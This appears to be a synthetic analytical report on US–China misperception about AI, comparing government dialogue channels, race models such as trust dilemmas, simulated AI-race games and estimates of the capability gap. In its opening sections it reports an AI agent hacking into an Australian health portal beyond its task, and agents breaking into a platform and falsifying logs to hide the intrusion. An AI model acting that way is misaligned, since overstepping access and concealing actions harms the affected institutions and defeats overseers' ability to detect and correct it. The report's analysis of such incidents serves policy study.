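# Misperception between the United States and China over AI, and whether government dialogue channels reduce it

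## What misperception is, and what kinds of channel exist between governments

In international relations, a misperception is a false belief about a rival's capabilities or intentions that affects what a government does. The United States and China each hold beliefs about how capable the other's artificial intelligence (AI) is, how soon it will improve, and what the other government means to do with it. Governments that worry about misjudging one another have long kept standing channels for talking, from direct lines between leaders to private meetings of scholars. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set one up for AI incidents.

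Suppose that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision, breaks into a hospital network in one of the two countries, and technicians trace it to a company in the other. The victim's government has a few hours to decide whether this is an accident, a crime or an attack. It would contact the company about an accident and make a police request about a crime, but respond to an attack with measures that may themselves alarm the other side. The traces on the network may look much alike in all three cases. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in November 2026 that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

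Part of this has already happened, though between allies. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal agent of the American company OpenAI was working on a question about medical spending on 19 June 2026, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent first entered the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy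 officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive and ordered an investigation. Nobody in Canberra seems to have feared an American attack. If Chinese technicians had found the same intruder on a Chinese government server, with no email from the company to explain it, they would have had much less reason to assume an accident. The agent's behaviour might also have misled them. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that they tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs, which an investigator would ordinarily take as evidence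 that somebody meant to break in.

This report focuses mainly on the United States and China because they have the strongest AI industries and each regards the other as its main rival. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in the VOA report that America leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Russia has a nuclear arsenal comparable to America's, and the Soviet Union was the other party to most of the older channels, but Russia's main AI developers, Sber and Yandex, have no model that rivals the leading American and Chinese models.

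### Capability, intention and interest

The political scientist Robert Jervis helped make misperception a subject of study. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, he started from the point that a government has to predict what others will do, and so acts on an image of them that may be wrong. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) used the word broadly, to include wrong inferences, wrong forecasts of consequences and wrong guesses about how others will react to one's policies.

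Capability uncertainty means not knowing what a rival's systems can do, or how soon they will do more. Intention uncertainty means not knowing whether the rival seeks safety or advantage, or how it would use what it builds. A government can be well informed about one and ignorant about the other. For example, American analysts know that Chinese AI companies say they concentrate on practical applications and have far less money than their American competitors. Some still wonder whether the talk of applications is a "fake out" for a hidden programme to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, described this suspicion to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026.

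Governments can usually observe some evidence of a rival's capabilities, such as chips, data centres or published models, but they have less evidence of its intentions, which can also change. Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors to do the same, so even a correct reading of a rival's aims may go out of date.

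Jervis observed in 1988 that when a rival does something unexpected and unwelcome, officials tend to conclude that they misread its motives, when they may have misread its situation. China's emphasis on applications could reflect modest aims, but it could equally reflect a shortage of computing power, which is how Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, explained China's position to the Los Angeles Times. The two explanations lead to different forecasts of what Beijing would do if it had more chips.

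History does not show that one kind of error is always more dangerous. According to the historian Ernest May, whom Jervis cites with some reservations, governments before 1914 judged their adversaries' intentions better than their capabilities, and all of them expected a short war. In the 1930s the larger errors concerned intentions. The appeasers misread Hitler, and in the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. Both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war, so a channel that only improves each side's opinion of the other does not necessarily make that opinion more accurate.

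Some conflicts do not rest on misperception. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Its leaders judged that their military position was getting worse and that fighting was better than waiting. Better information about Russia would not have removed the quarrel, since the two empires wanted things they could not both have. The same is true of part of the rivalry over AI. President Trump has said that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China, and the United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips, which Chinese companies want. Each side understands the other's position reasonably well, so a clearer explanation would not resolve the disagreement.

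Telling the two apart is hard, even for historians with open archives. Jervis listed the obstacles. Leaders' private beliefs are hard to separate from those they want others to think they hold. Only a war reveals the true military balance. Intentions may never be known, and scholars still dispute whether Britain read Germany correctly before 1914. A leader who thought a rival was *probably* aggressive was not necessarily wrong if the rival turned out to be peaceful. A correct belief does not prove good judgement either. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, saw early what Hitler would do, but it is not clear that he had better evidence than the colleagues who disagreed with him. Anyone who claims that a channel corrected a false belief therefore has to establish what the government believed before, what was true, and why that belief changed.

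### The security dilemma

Accurate knowledge of a rival's present intentions may not be enough either. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe. Jervis contrasted this with a householder who puts bars on the windows, which makes the house safer and worries only burglars. States seldom have such purely defensive measures available. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw an offensive weapon pointed at them. Jervis thought they were half right. The German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own fleet already put German trade and colonies at risk, whether or not anyone in London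 intended it.

An AI model that finds weaknesses in software raises the same difficulty. A government can use it to repair its own networks or to break into a rival's, and the rival cannot tell which use is intended just from knowing that the model exists. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits the security dilemma with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. Scholars call this process the spiral model. Critics who favor the deterrence model reply that the rival is sometimes as aggressive as it looks.

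### Slow and fast misjudgement

In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy (1983) described several ways a false belief can lead to war, including arms races, preemptive strikes and a failure to prepare. He did not sort them by how quickly they lead to war, but that speed greatly affects what talks between governments can do.

In a slow misjudgement, a government decides that its rival is ahead, or is preparing to use a lead aggressively, and spends years setting budgets, building laboratories and writing export rules based on that belief. It has time to gather evidence against the belief, but the belief can also harden in that time. Jervis noted that people sometimes adjust their perceptions to fit what they have already done. An official who has defended a large programme for five years has reasons to keep believing in the threat that justified it.

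A fast misjudgement plays out over the hours of a crisis, when a government has little evidence and a narrower question to answer: who did this, and is more coming? The danger depends partly on how long the government can safely wait. Jervis gives an example from after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the Channel, could wait until an adversary had shown its aims, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then and had to react to much weaker signs. AI may move more states towards Austria's position. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao warns that a technical failure may be mistaken for a deliberate act and that the speed of AI systems leaves less time to work out which it was. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can speed up escalation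 and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Neither warning is based on a crisis that took this course.

Slow misperception contributes to the fast kind. Officials who have thought of the other side as aggressive for years will tend to see aggression in an unexplained intrusion when they have to interpret it quickly and with incomplete evidence. The remedies differ, however. Correcting a slow misperception takes repeated contact and evidence that analysts can check, while a fast one can be corrected only if someone who knows the facts reaches a decision-maker in time and is believed.

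### The kinds of channel

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks include only officials, Track 2 talks include only private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. The first four channels in the table are Track 1. The speeds listed are typical, but a line that works in minutes is of little use if the other side doesn't answer.

| Channel | Who speaks | How fast | Misjudgement it mainly addresses |
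|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | Heads of state or government, with staff and translators | Minutes to hours | Fast: is this an attack, and what will you do next? |
| Military line | Defence ministers or commanders | Minutes to hours | Fast: what are these forces doing? |
| Notification centre | Duty officers, using agreed forms | Minutes after an event; days ahead of a planned one | Fast: what was that event? |
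| Regular official dialogue | Diplomats and specialists from ministries | Weeks or months between rounds | Slow: aims, policies, views of risk |
| Track 1.5 | Officials and private experts | Months | Slow: aims and the reasoning behind them |
| Track 2 | Scholars, engineers, retired officials | Months to years | Slow: technical facts and the meaning of terms |

A leaders' hotline connects people who can commit their states, but they can share only what they know. If the June intrusion had hit a Chinese ministry and Xi Jinping had called Washington that morning, the American president could truthfully have said that he had ordered nothing. He could not have explained what had happened, because OpenAI itself identified the episode only later, in a review of old records. His denial would also have been cheap talk, meaning that he gave up nothing by making it, and a president who had ordered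 the attack would have said the same.

Military lines connect people who are closer to the event. A commander can explain why a ship turned or an aircraft came near, and can order it to move away. This works for forces under the commander's control, but not for a private company's software.

Duty officers at notification centres exchange standard messages about specified events, such as missile tests, preferably in advance, so that the other side expects what its sensors detect. Because the messages are routine, sending one does not signal alarm. The "communication channel" for AI incidents that Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported after the September summit may come to resemble a notification centre more than a leaders' hotline. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it would probably need dedicated technical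 staff, an agreed threshold for what to report, and laws in both countries requiring companies to tell their own governments first. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thought that an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly go to the two leaders. Under that design, technicians would establish the facts and refer the few cases that need a political decision to the leaders by hotline.

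Regular dialogue is suited to correcting misjudgements that form slowly. Officials who meet on a schedule can ask why the other side passed a law or built a data centre, and can compare this year's answer with last year's. Summits let leaders do some of this themselves. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim for official AI talks is a first conversation about how each country sees the risks. Scheduled meetings don't help in an emergency, though, and officials at formal talks tend to read out positions their governments have approved.

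Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues exist largely to let people talk without committing their governments. An engineer who speaks only for herself can concede that a test is unreliable, or try out an idea that no ministry has approved, and her government can disown what she said. Such meetings suit some of the work that Xiao proposes for the two countries, including scenario exercises on system failures and a common vocabulary for risk. But private experts cannot promise anything on their governments' behalf, and they may know little about secret programmes. What they learn changes policy only if someone in government asks them about it and trusts the answer. Foreign listeners must also guess how freely a participant can speak, a question that American experts often raise about scholars at Chinese state institutions.

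## How uncertainty about a rival can produce a race

A government that cannot tell what its rival wants risks two opposite mistakes. It may arm against a rival that meant no harm and frighten that rival into arming too, or it may hold back while the rival prepares to attack. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described two schools of thought, each centered on one of these mistakes.

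People who favour the spiral model usually have 1914 in mind. In their view, threats and new weapons make a nervous rival more nervous. The rival arms in response, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. They recommend restraint and reassurance, beginning with steps small enough to do little harm if the government has misjudged its rival. People who favour the deterrence model think of Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler. They argue that an aggressor reads a concession as weakness and asks for more, so a government should arm, make its threats clear and show that it will carry them out.

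Each of these policies does harm if the other model is correct, and it is often unclear from the evidence which model is. A rival that builds more weapons after a threat may be frightened, as the spiral model predicts, or it may be an aggressor that the threat was too weak to stop. Jervis thought neither model was right in general. He thought the two camps mostly disagreed about one particular rival's intentions, though they often argued as if they disagreed about general laws of politics.

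He also thought that officials tend to see a rival as more hostile and more unified than it is. A general's speech, a regulator's new rule and a company's order for chips may come from three organizations that barely talk to one another, but a foreign analyst can easily see them as parts of one plan. Officials also assume that their own peaceful aims are obvious. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said that Khrushchev did not need to be convinced of America's good intentions because he already knew that the United States was not an aggressor. Anyone who believes this will find it hard to explain Soviet weapons as a response to fear. These biases make a needless race more likely.

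### A race that neither side wants

Two governments can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. Jervis (1978) illustrates this with an example from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone keeps his place, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter prefers his share of the stag, but if he suspects that another will leave, he does better to take the rabbit himself. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

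Suppose two states must each decide whether to race for a powerful AI system or hold back. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to the state making the choice.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the other state restrains itself, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, because it yields 4 if the other state restrains itself and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* exceeds 2/3.

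Now suppose that the true chance is 80%, but the government believes it is 50%. It expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If it had known the true chance, it would have expected 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, and would have held back. The other state sees it racing and has good reason to race as well. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Each can then cite the other's racing as evidence that its suspicion was correct, so the mistake may never be discovered.

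Reassurance changes the government's decision only if it raises the estimate above two-thirds. If talks raise it from 50% to 60%, the government has a more accurate opinion of its rival but still races.

The threshold also depends on how much a state loses by being the only one to hold back. If that outcome is worth −4, perhaps because the winner could dictate terms to the loser, holding back is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. A government that correctly estimates an 80% chance that its rival will hold back would then race. More accurate information would not change that decision unless the rival also became more likely to hold back.

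In a prisoner's dilemma, better information about the other side's choice does not help. The table becomes a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, so that it beats mutual restraint. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for every value of *p*. Even a government certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing. Economists have shown that restraint can survive if the same players meet repeatedly and can punish cheating. Each player must then be able to notice when the other cheats, so information matters again, but mainly information about what the rival has done.

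### Which game AI resembles

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, it accepts two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. On these assumptions, other nuclear powers would have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it, and whoever commanded it at home could overthrow a democratic government. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, provided that it can trust the others not to build it.

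In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state whenever the chance that its rival will also restrain itself is above one in nine. They conclude that even quite imperfect verification, meaning checks that a rival is keeping its word, would be enough.

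In another example from the same paper, the United States needs much more trust in China before it would abstain from building a superintelligence. It believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of one if it builds it. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers an equally bad outcome. It therefore builds, and would abstain only if it were more than 90% confident of Chinese restraint. Both examples are trust dilemmas, but the previous one requires about 11% confidence and this one 90%. A government therefore can't work out how much trust it needs just from knowing that a race is a trust dilemma. The amount depends on estimates of danger, about which experts disagree widely.

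*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a problem among companies that looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. A company that deploys AI systems without properly checking them keeps the gains, while all of society shares the risk. Deploying unchecked systems is then rational for each company but bad for everyone collectively. A race between states would follow the same pattern if each state could pass the risk on to others. Under Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, no state could do this, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its builder as much as anyone else.

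Which game applies depends largely on how big the shared danger is compared with the prize. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar condition for companies. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot reliably observe whether the others have stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping another will give up first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the question to countries. It gives the winner's advantage a value between 0, where winning brings no special benefit, and 1, where the winner takes everything, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

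Neither game describes AI under every assumption, and the two governments may not think they are playing the same one. Suppose one sees a grave danger in superintelligence, while the other sees little danger and a very large prize. The first would hold back if the second did, but the second would race regardless, so the first has good reason to race too. To predict what a rival will do, a government therefore needs to know both whether the rival's leaders are hostile and how dangerous they think the technology is.

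Verifying an agreement can also change the payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a two-bloc race in which the first side to break an agreement improves its chance of winning, but both sides lose the safety the agreement gave them. Good verification makes it harder for a side that cheats to build a large lead before the other responds. In the table above, quick detection might reduce the value of racing alone from 5 back to 3, turning a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

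### How a small chance of hostility spreads

Both games so far treat the other side's behaviour as a single number. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled where that number comes from in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, two governments choose at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows how much financial or political trouble arming would cause it, but not how much it would cause the other. For nearly all governments, the best outcome is that neither arms. A small minority would face so little trouble, or find arming so attractive, that they will arm whatever the other does.

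An example shows why that minority matters. Suppose the cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Being the only armed state brings a gain of 0.5, and being the only unarmed state brings a loss of 11. The 5% of governments with costs below 0.5 will always arm.

A government whose cost of arming is 1 would not arm against a rival it knew to be peaceful, because it would gain only 0.5. But it faces a 5% chance of a rival that always arms. Arming saves it 0.55 on average by avoiding the loss of 11 it would suffer if only the rival armed, and brings another 0.475 on average from the 95% chance of being the only armed state. The total of 1.025 is slightly more than the cost, so the government arms. Every other government with a cost below 1.025 does the same, which raises the share of possible rivals that arm to about 10%. At that level of risk, governments with costs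 up to about 1.6 also arm, which raises the share again. After twelve more steps, every government arms.

Both governments in this example arm, although neither holds a false belief. Each knows that 95% of possible rivals would be content to stay unarmed if they could count on the other side to do the same. But each fears that its rival is among the other 5%, or that its rival will arm out of the same fear, and so on. To stop this, each government would need to learn something about the particular rival it faces, because accurate knowledge of governments in general is not enough.

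The process can also stop early. If all the governments outside the hostile 5% had costs above 2, none of them would arm in the first round, and fear would not spread. Baliga and Sjöström's result requires enough governments at each level of cost that the prospect of their arming leads those at the next level to arm too. Baliga and Sjöström also found that cheap talk can sometimes prevent the race.

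### When knowing the rival's position adds danger

Uncertainty about capability works differently from uncertainty about intentions, and can make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

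A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team's enmity toward its rivals ranges from 0, where it does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. When the parameter μ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 2:

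| What the teams know | Full enmity (1) | Half enmity (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, have no particular reason to think they need to cut corners on safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. Once every team's capability is public, the leader chooses its precautions based on its lead over the second team. At full enmity, its safety level equals that lead, up to the maximum of 1. A leader 0.2 ahead therefore accepts an 80% chance of disaster, because with more precautions it could lose to the team behind. A leader at least 1 ahead can be completely safe without losing, but with these numbers that happens in only a quarter of cases.

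Governments usually know more about their own programmes than about a rival's, so the second and third rows are the more relevant comparison for them. At full enmity, sharing the information raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Halving the enmity while everything is public lowers the risk from 42% to 23%, a much larger reduction than secrecy achieves. Armstrong and colleagues also found cases where openness is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 0.5, so that cutting corners matters a great deal, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability, 67% when everything is public, and 50% under complete ignorance.

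These results concern correct information, but a false belief about the gap can be worse than either secrecy or openness. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.8 ahead but thinks it is only 0.2 ahead would keep a safety level of 0.2 when 0.8 would have been enough to win, raising the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. Telling this leader the truth would make everyone safer, but telling a leader that wrongly thinks itself far ahead would increase the danger.

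Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied the idea to states competing over a dangerous military technology. As in the earlier model, states trade safety for speed and a disaster harms all of them, and the paper compares cases where information about capabilities is unknown, private or public. That model always gives victory to the highest score, but here a race can be more or less decisive, depending on how much a small lead changes the odds of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are revealed, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close have more reason to cut corners. A government deciding whether to disclose its position would therefore first need some idea of how close its rival is.

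The rival's response also depends on hostility. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state which is behind will leave a risky technology alone until it catches up with the leader, if the two are only moderately adversarial or if the laggard is not very capable. A capable laggard in a more hostile rivalry is more worrying. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), near the end of such a race, a laggard with perfect information learns that its rival is about to reach the point where deploying artificial general intelligence becomes worthwhile. Expecting to lose everything, it may deploy its own system before it is safe. Because verification can reduce racing in the early years and still allow this rush to deploy at the end, the paper recommends combining it with an agreement to share the winner's gains.

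None of these models includes the ordinary benefits of talking, such as building trust or agreeing on joint precautions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy may make agreement harder to reach. Their results are a reason for governments to be careful about which facts they exchange. A government can explain how a safety test works without revealing who is ahead, but it may reveal this if it tells a rival how soon a new model will be ready.

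### Attacking before the rival wins

A state that thinks it is losing the race can try to stop the leader instead of speeding up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state close to a decisive lead in AI should expect sabotage. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks on the training of a model and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. The three saw this threat as a possible source of stability, because governments have little reason to bid for dominance if they all know that others will disable the attempt. The paper's term for this arrangement is mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

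Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect comparison because it relies on threatening to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. A government trying to stop a rival's AI project must act on a judgement about how capable a computer program is about to become. It could wait until the rival has already won, or act too soon and attack an ordinary research project, giving the victim every reason to strike back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. They might even go to war with each expecting to win, particularly if one had secretly disabled part of the other's defences.

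The three risks in their title are that a country that starts a race may lose it, that the race may lead to war, and that humanity may lose control of the AI. They fear war because a sudden improvement in AI could shift the balance of power, for example by helping one side find the other's missile submarines, and a state expecting such a shift would be quick to use force in a crisis.

Some scholars think this fear is overdone. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their ability to retaliate with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to erase any lead before the leading state can use it. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI improves gradually, other states can keep up, and there is no single moment when the leading state becomes unbeatable. These are good reasons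 not to strike, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear is dangerous even if it is unjustified, because leaders in a crisis act on what they believe. Fearon's argument would therefore reduce the danger only if those leaders accepted it.

Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, it can hide its progress, or its rivals believe they still have a good chance of winning. They consider the first condition inconsistent with the case for racing, since a rival that doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean is not competing for it. They doubt the second because an AI project needs large data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers, all of which leave traces. If a state does keep its project secret, a rival whose spies can steal the results will keep pace, and a rival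 whose spies can't will have more reason to attack.

The third circumstance conflicts with the race models. A close contest gives the laggard hope, which makes it less tempted to attack, but leaves the leader no margin for safety. A large gap lets the leader be careful, but the laggard may decide that force is its only chance. Telling each side the truth about the gap therefore reduces one of these dangers and may increase the other. A government that discloses a commanding lead would need to convince its rival that it does not intend to use the lead against it.

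### Simulated races, 2020–2024

No great power has yet attacked another to stop an AI project, so researchers have asked people to play the role of governments. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represented the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among AI technologies without knowing the other teams' choices. It could also keep its moves secret after the turn. A facilitator decided what happened next, often using dice.

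In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced level of AI. The losing side tended to see the leader's success as a threat to its existence unless an earlier agreement protected its independence. But in the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. No team chose to delay deploying its most advanced system for safety reasons, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

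Secrecy seems to have made things worse. Teams often stole models or research secrets, and the victims learned late in the game that they had lost their lead. The facilitators also noticed that building up conventional military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, and suggested that this might be because players acquired armies in public but could develop cyber weapons in secret. This is hard to reconcile with the models in which openness adds to the danger, but information about military strength is different from information about progress in AI research, and the facilitators never compared otherwise identical games with and without secrecy.

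Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "information asymmetry" mostly to mean the gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows. In most games, the companies moved faster than governments could regulate, and officials were still dealing with one generation of AI when the next arrived. The same gap would limit what a leader could tell a rival over a hotline.

The games are weak evidence about how Washington or Beijing would behave. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on its outcomes and wrote the paper from memory. They had completed a standard written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, and many worked on AI or AI risk. They were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, and they faced no real consequences for launching a war. The design also encouraged some of the results. The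 game gave teams fixed victory conditions, which the facilitators admit made it implicitly zero-sum, and technology advanced faster in the game than the designers expected in reality. Real progress later came closer to the game's pace than they had expected. But they had built the game around established companies, and by 2024 start-ups were producing many of the leading models.

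## What Washington and Beijing believe about each other's AI

Washington and Beijing each have to estimate how advanced the other's AI is from published models, test results, company announcements and what their spies can find. Each gets some things right and others wrong.

As Jervis warned, leaders' stated beliefs may differ from their private ones. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three research assistants in Shanghai, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying around the May summit that America could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He may have believed this, but it was also useful to say before a negotiation. Accounts of private conversations are more revealing, but they are rare and usually second-hand.

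### Why AI is harder to judge than missiles

AI capability is harder to assess from outside than a missile force. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and radar can track test flights. Analysts can also find data centres and estimate how many chips they hold, but the same chips can produce a strong or weak model, depending on the engineers' methods. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who think American companies rely on plentiful chips while Chinese companies try to do more with fewer. A finished model is also a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost, so analysts can't count models the way they count missiles.

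Civilian and military users can share the same model. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), is a general-purpose model that any business can download and use to write software. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it and found that it would also help develop cyberattacks (CAISI 2026). An American analyst can't tell from the model's existence whether the Chinese army uses it, or for what.

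The research group Epoch AI warns that leading American companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The companies also block dangerous requests in the models they sell. British and American government testers switched these blocks off before comparing Chinese and American models in July, so they saw results that a Chinese analyst with an ordinary account could not have seen. Americans have had a better view of Chinese AI because most leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. That may not last. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users.

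Trade restrictions can also make a rival harder to observe. Simon Thomas, who runs the electronics company Paragraf, argues in Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* (2026) that export controls may blind Western countries to what China builds next. A supplier knows roughly what its customers can do and loses that knowledge when they start making their own equipment.

Language creates another imbalance. Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, observed that Chinese media quickly translated interviews with prominent Western AI figures, while English-speaking readers rarely followed Chinese debates. If that is still true, Beijing probably understands American arguments about AI better than Washington understands Chinese ones.

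Developers can't always tell what their systems will do next. *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it* (Edesess, 2026) reports that Fu Hongyu, policy lead at the Chinese company Alibaba, called this "common ignorance" at a Hong Kong conference in April 2026. Even spies in every Chinese and American laboratory might not be able to tell a government how capable next year's models will be.

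### How far Chinese models trail

In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model cheaper than comparable American ones. Hardly anyone had heard of the company, and the news caused American technology shares to lose $1 trillion in value, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* describes the American lead as a strategic buffer that policymakers had once counted on. In February 2025, R1 briefly matched the best American system in Stanford University's comparison. The belief that Chinese developers were far behind was therefore false, but the fall in share prices shows only that investors held it. Officials with access to intelligence may have been less surprised.

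A similar surprise came in July 2026, when Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, placed third in the world in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that by mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models. An official's view of Chinese AI formed in July would therefore have been out of date two months later.

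Several organisations have tried to measure the gap in months, as the age of the American or closed model that a new Chinese or open-weight model can match. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, covering five fields. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only the skills needed for cyberattacks. Epoch AI published its own cyber comparison in October and summarises it in *Open-weight models*.

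| Source | Date | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

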